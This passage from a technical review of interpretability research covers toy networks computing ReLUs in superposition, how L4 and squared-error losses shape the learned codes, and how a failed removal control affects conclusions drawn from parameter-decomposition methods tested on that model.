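The network is only moderately accurate by the theory's stricter standard, which requires every output to be within a small error of the right answer. Borobia and colleagues proved a bound which implies that, with 50 neurons, at least one output must be wrong by 0.09 or more for at least one choice of a single active feature with the value 1. The trained network's typical error on the active output is about twice that. A later layer would have to tolerate errors of this size or correct the scale.

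### An independent comparison of the two losses

Borobia and colleagues trained networks on the same clean task with each loss and examined the input weights. They asked how many features can be active at once before some feature becomes unrecognisable, meaning that no linear rule with a threshold can always tell whether it is on. The test used on-or-off inputs, although the networks had trained on continuous ones.

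With 50 neurons and 100 features, the L4-trained networks passed with up to about four active features, and untrained random weights passed with up to about three. The networks trained on squared error failed even with one active feature, as expected if half the features are ignored. These results are for the worst feature in each network, so most features would be recognisable in samples with more active features. Training with $p=0.02$ instead of 0.01 made no noticeable difference at this size.

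This confirms that the loss determines whether the network keeps all 100 features distinguishable. It also matches the finding from the designed codes that training adds little, because random weights do nearly as well as trained ones. The absolute limit grew with network size, reaching about ten active features with 400 neurons and 800 features, but the trained networks' relative advantage over random weights shrank from 42% to 18%. Borobia and colleagues used the same number of training steps at every size, so the largest networks may have needed more.

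Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried two other sizes and measured only the spread of the errors. The coefficient of variation was 0.06 with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional embedding. It was 0.20 with the original 100 features and 50 neurons but an embedding of only 50 dimensions. They call these results indications of superposition, not confirmations. This caution is sensible because paired features would also produce a low coefficient.

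### Is the loss the new hidden term?

The 2025 result disappeared when researchers removed the mixing term, and the 2026 result disappears when they replace L4 loss with squared error. But the mixing term changed the correct answers, so a low loss no longer measured how well the network computed the ReLUs. L4 loss keeps the same correct answers and changes only how much errors of different sizes count.

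L4 loss penalizes small leaks only lightly. This is similar to Roe and Goldstein's linear model, where the loss put almost no penalty on interference. But L4 still penalizes interference enough that a single neuron sending the same value to all 100 outputs would do far worse than a network that always returns zero.

Whether L4 loss is a fair measure depends on what comes after the layer. If later steps need only a rough value for each feature, many small errors are better than a few complete failures, and L4 loss reflects this better than squared error does. If later steps need exact values, so that the total error matters, squared error is the right measure and sharing neurons brings almost no benefit. The experiment shows that training can find a shared solution when the objective favours one, but not that the objectives of larger networks do.

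Researchers have trained the model on squared error with and without the mixing term, but on L4 loss only without it. Training on L4 loss with the mixing term would show whether the codewords survive when the labels also reward groupings based on $M$.

### Sparse codes in a second trained network

Gibson, in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), found a similar code with a different task and loss. The network's input combines a few tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary, with random positive weights. The network should assign equal probability to these tokens and zero probability to all others. The vocabulary is much larger than the space in which the network represents its tokens. Gibson used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, as the loss.

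The network assigned each token a small set of hidden neurons. Gibson compares this to a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores a set of items by switching on several positions in a list for each one. The filter tests whether an item is in the set by checking that all of the item's positions are on. It never misses a stored item, but it sometimes accepts an item that was not stored, because other items have switched on all of the same positions.

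The trained network made this kind of mistake. When the chosen tokens' neurons covered all of another token's neurons, that token received about as much probability as the chosen ones. Tokens with all but one of their neurons covered received much less. The patterns of large input weights and negative output weights also matched perfectly.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe Gibson's study as concurrent and similar in spirit, but Gibson's network only has to identify which inputs are active, while theirs must also return the inputs' values. Identifying active inputs is a discrete task, the first of Bushnaq's three suggestions. Two different remedies led to sparse binary codes, so the codes are less likely to be specific to fourth powers.

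Gibson's evidence is less complete in some respects. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* includes no comparison with training on squared error. Gibson also calls the account incomplete because the proposed mechanism does not explain why the output probabilities are so nearly equal.

Before Gibson's study, Elhage and colleagues had trained small networks to compute absolute values in superposition, and *Compressed Computation* had studied in 2025 whether networks with a restricted hidden layer could learn the pairwise AND task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's claim that there were no toy models before Gibson's study in which computation in superposition arose through training is therefore a little too strong.

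### What remains unexplained

The three-number description gives errors about 3% larger than the trained network's, and nobody has fully explained the difference. Part of it comes from variation in the large input weights. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, and this accounts for about 67% of the variation. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the weights freely to a biregular code, in which every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, the weights varied almost as much as in the trained network, so sharing the load between neurons cannot fully explain the variation.

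The output weights also differ slightly from a scaled pseudoinverse. Their similarity to it seems to depend on training both layers together. When Borobia and colleagues trained only the output weights, on top of fixed random input weights, the trained weights produced almost twice as much interference between features as the pseudoinverse would have, but had a lower L4 loss than the unscaled pseudoinverse. When both layers trained together, the interference was within 3% of the minimum.

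It is also unclear why training on squared error finds the naive solution so reliably. A neutral loss should allow many outcomes, as it did in Linda and Phil's small linear networks, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's ReLU networks all learned the naive solution. Slight differences in loss when several features are active might favor that solution, or the ReLU might make dedicated neurons easier to reach by small steps. No published experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

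The network has only one layer of neurons, so no later layer has to use its approximate outputs. In Hänni and colleagues' constructions, further layers correct the errors before they accumulate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ask whether a deeper network would develop anything like these error-correcting layers, and whether training would still produce superposition there.

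## What a failed control means for methods tested on the model

Braun and colleagues built the compressed computation model to test a method for splitting weights into mechanisms, and in June 2025 three researchers used it again to test a successor. Both tests assumed that the correct answer was 50 neurons computing 100 ReLUs. The failed removal control cast doubt on that assumption, and therefore on the standard used to judge both methods.

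### How the two methods work

Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of components, each with as many parameters as the whole network. Braun and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input, keep only the highest-scoring ones, and train their sum to reproduce the network's output.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these large components with rank-one pieces, matrices that each read from a single direction and write to a single direction. For each input, small auxiliary networks predict how important each piece is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training multiplies every piece by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A penalty pushes the predicted importances towards zero. A piece with importance 0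 must therefore be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with the others. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) calls this version more practical because it no longer fixes the number of active components in advance.

### What they found in this network

Braun and colleagues expected 100 components, one per feature, but trained 130 because components often "die" during training, meaning that no input activates them. After training, each of the 100 features had a component that used the same neurons as the original network, but less strongly. They attributed much of this shrinkage to a setting that sometimes forced more components to be active than there were active features.

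They also tested the components by removing half of them at random. When only input 42 was on, the output barely changed if the component for feature 42 remained, but changed a great deal if that component was removed. The result was less clear on ordinary training inputs because some components also carried part of a second feature's computation, so removing them damaged the output whenever that second feature was active. In the two-layer version, more of the components helped compute two features.

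Bushnaq and colleagues got a cleaner result for the input weights, which split into 100 pieces, one per feature, with almost no shrinkage. The output weights split into 50 pieces, but many of these were active together even when only one feature was on, so the team concluded that the output weights are a single component of rank 50. The older method had split them into about 100 components, one per feature. They called that split incorrect, attributing it to a badly chosen setting.

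The same pattern appeared in the two-layer version and in a new three-layer one, with 51 neurons and 102 features, though the results for these deeper networks varied with the random seed.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure whether to expect one component or 100 for the output weights, and they settled the question largely by looking at what the new method produced. Their reasons for trusting it are sensible, since the new components match the network's weights more closely and do not mix features. But the method supplied this part of the answer it was checked against, so agreement on this part can't count as a test it passed.

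### The objections and the replies

In late June 2025, readers raised several objections in the comments on the stochastic decomposition paper, and one of the authors replied.

One objection was that the method had found nothing of interest. The input weights read 100 features from a 1,000-dimensional space, where they are easy to separate. The difficult step is getting information about 100 features out of 50 neurons, and the method did not split the output weights. The author replied that they probably should not be split. In a network that computes in superposition, he expected the input weights to be a sum of many separate parts, but reading out each circuit separately would add a lot of noise. He had made this mistake in earlier theoretical work, until Linda Linsefors corrected him.

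Two short calculations support both sides. The first, from a reader's comment, concerns the input weights. The 100 embedded directions are linearly independent, so for each feature there is a rank-one piece that responds to that feature and gives exactly zero for the other 99. Together, these pieces reproduce the input weights on every input, whatever the weights are. A network with random input weights should therefore also split into 100 pieces, so we learn little from the count about what the neurons compute. The count is still somewhat informative, because a naive network would give only 50 pieces, as would the paired network, where one piece can serve both features of a pair.

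The second calculation, which is not in the paper or the comments, concerns the output weights. Suppose that 100 rank-one pieces, one per feature, add up to the output weights, and that piece $i$ alone produces a fraction $g_i$ of what the neurons should output for feature $i$. In the 50-dimensional space of neuron activity, the pieces must add up to the identity matrix. Its diagonal sums to 50, and each piece contributes $g_i$ to that sum, so

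$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} g_i=\frac{50}{100}=\frac12.$$

On average, each piece can supply only half of its feature's output. This fits what Bushnaq and colleagues saw when they set the penalty on importance too high, which split the output weights into roughly one piece per feature and raised the error in reproducing the network. The author's reply is therefore right about this network, whether or not the network computes in superposition.

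In a related exchange, a reader believed that the method could never split a matrix into more pieces than the larger of its two dimensions. The author disagreed, citing a preliminary result on a very small language model, but acknowledged that none of the paper's toy models directly showed the method splitting a matrix into more pieces than that.

The second main objection was based on the removal control. If the network does not compute in superposition, testing the method on it cannot show that the method works on networks that do. The author agreed that this made the model "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped".

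A reader pointed out that the embedding is fixed, so training cannot change how features interfere with each other. Training can change this in real networks, and the reader expected it to make the interference helpful. The author doubted this, arguing that interference between circuits cannot be made helpful in general, and that if it were, superposition would probably be the wrong description of the network.

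Nobody tested either prediction on this model, but an example shows that a trainable embedding would not have fixed the model. Suppose training arranged the features in pairs, with a dot product of −1/3 within each pair and 0 between pairs. If each pair shares one neuron, which sends two thirds of its value to both outputs, the loss per feature for very sparse inputs is 1/18, or about 0.056. That is lower than the original network's loss of about 0.06, even though each neuron responds the same way to both features in its pair. Training the embedding would have given the network a better way to use the mixing term.

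### Two claims that need different evidence

The results could support two claims. One is that the methods find components faithful to this particular network. The other is that they work on computation in superposition.

The first claim mostly holds. Both methods compare the decomposed network's outputs with the original network's outputs, not with the labels, so an unintended term in the labels does not distort the comparison. The network does share neurons between features, and both methods still separated the features, which a neuron-by-neuron description would not have done.

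The description of the components has to change. Braun and colleagues wrote that each one implements $x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for its own feature, but the neurons also supply part of the mixing, so a component also has to write to other features' outputs. The charts in both papers could not have shown this, because they measure only how strongly each neuron connects a feature's input to the same feature's output. That covers 100 of the 10,000 input-output pairs, and the mixing is in the other 9,900.

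This model no longer supports the second claim. The methods may still work on computation in superposition, but nobody had tested them on a trained example of it. Other results in the same papers are unaffected. Elhage and colleagues' model, which stores features in superposition, has no fixed path from input to output, so the same kind of mixing term cannot arise there. On that model, the newer method recovered the direction of every feature almost perfectly, with lengths within about 3% of the correct ones. The older method also found the directions, but its components were 6% to 11% too short.

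The table sorts the main published conclusions by what they depend on.

| Published conclusion | Depends on | After the failed control |
|---|---|---|
| The methods recover features stored in superposition | A different toy model | Unchanged |
| The components reproduce this network's outputs | Comparison with the network itself | Unchanged |
| The input weights have one component per feature | The network's weights and sparse inputs | Stands, but random weights should give the same count |
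| The output weights form one component | The network's weights | Stands for this network |
| Each component computes $x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ | The intended labels | Needs correcting to include the mixing |
| The methods separate computations in a network that computes more functions than it has neurons | The disputed mechanism | No longer supported |
| The same holds across two or three layers | The disputed mechanism, with the same embedding and residual connection | No longer supported, though the components may still be faithful |

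### What has happened since

The papers have changed little. Bushnaq and colleagues submitted their first version on 25 June 2025, with a footnote that already referred readers to Bhagat and colleagues for how the model might work. In a later version, they tidied some notation and added the sizes of the weight matrices. They still say that the network seems to reach a better loss by using several neurons for each feature, and they still group the model with those whose true mechanisms are known. The February 2025 text of Braun and colleagues' paper predates the control and has only their original caution about the mechanism.

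The L4 network could replace the old reference for checking decomposition methods. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim said in July 2026 that they planned to run such methods on it. By early October 2026, none of the posts linking to Bhagat and colleagues' study reported such a test.

Because this network's codewords are known, we can predict how its weights should split. The input weights should again split into 100 pieces, one per feature. The output weights should split into 50 pieces with about six active at a time, whereas the 50 in the 2025 network were mostly active together. When one positive feature is active, only the five to seven neurons in its codeword are on, so a method could give each neuron its own output piece and safely remove the pieces for the other neurons. This prediction isn't in the published work, and negative inputs might blur it slightly because they weakly activate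 many neurons. It would still be a harder test than the original, in which the researchers did not know what to expect from the output weights.

Meanwhile, researchers have moved on to larger networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a successor called adversarial parameter decomposition, and *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reports applying the approach to a transformer with 28 million non-embedding parameters. Nobody has a complete description of the mechanisms in a network of that size, so confidence in the results has to come partly from tests on small networks. An error in the description of a small network's mechanisms therefore matters more as the methods scale up.

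### Checking the answer key first

Researchers should run removal controls on a toy model before using it to evaluate other methods. Here the control required only retraining a small network with $M$ set to zero, and Braun and colleagues could have run it before publishing.

Another reason to check early is that researchers often tune a method's settings until it gives the expected components, so a mistaken answer key can affect the method as well as its score. Bushnaq and colleagues had some protection against this. When they set the importance penalty too high, the error in reproducing the network also rose, so they could detect the problem without the key. When they set it too low, several pieces became active for a single feature, and they could reject that result because the method is supposed to use as few pieces as possible.

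When a control fails after publication, it is useful to list the conclusions drawn from the model, as the table does, and check whether each one compares the method with the trained network, the intended task or the supposed mechanism. Sorting them this way keeps the sound evidence about shared neurons without leaving readers to believe that the methods passed a test nobody ran.

The test set should also include networks that lack the mechanism. For this task, these could include a naive network, a paired network and one with random input weights. Researchers should write down the expected number of pieces for each network before running the test. A method that gives the same decomposition for the random network as for the L4 network may be faithful to both, but researchers cannot use its output to tell which of them learned to compute in superposition.
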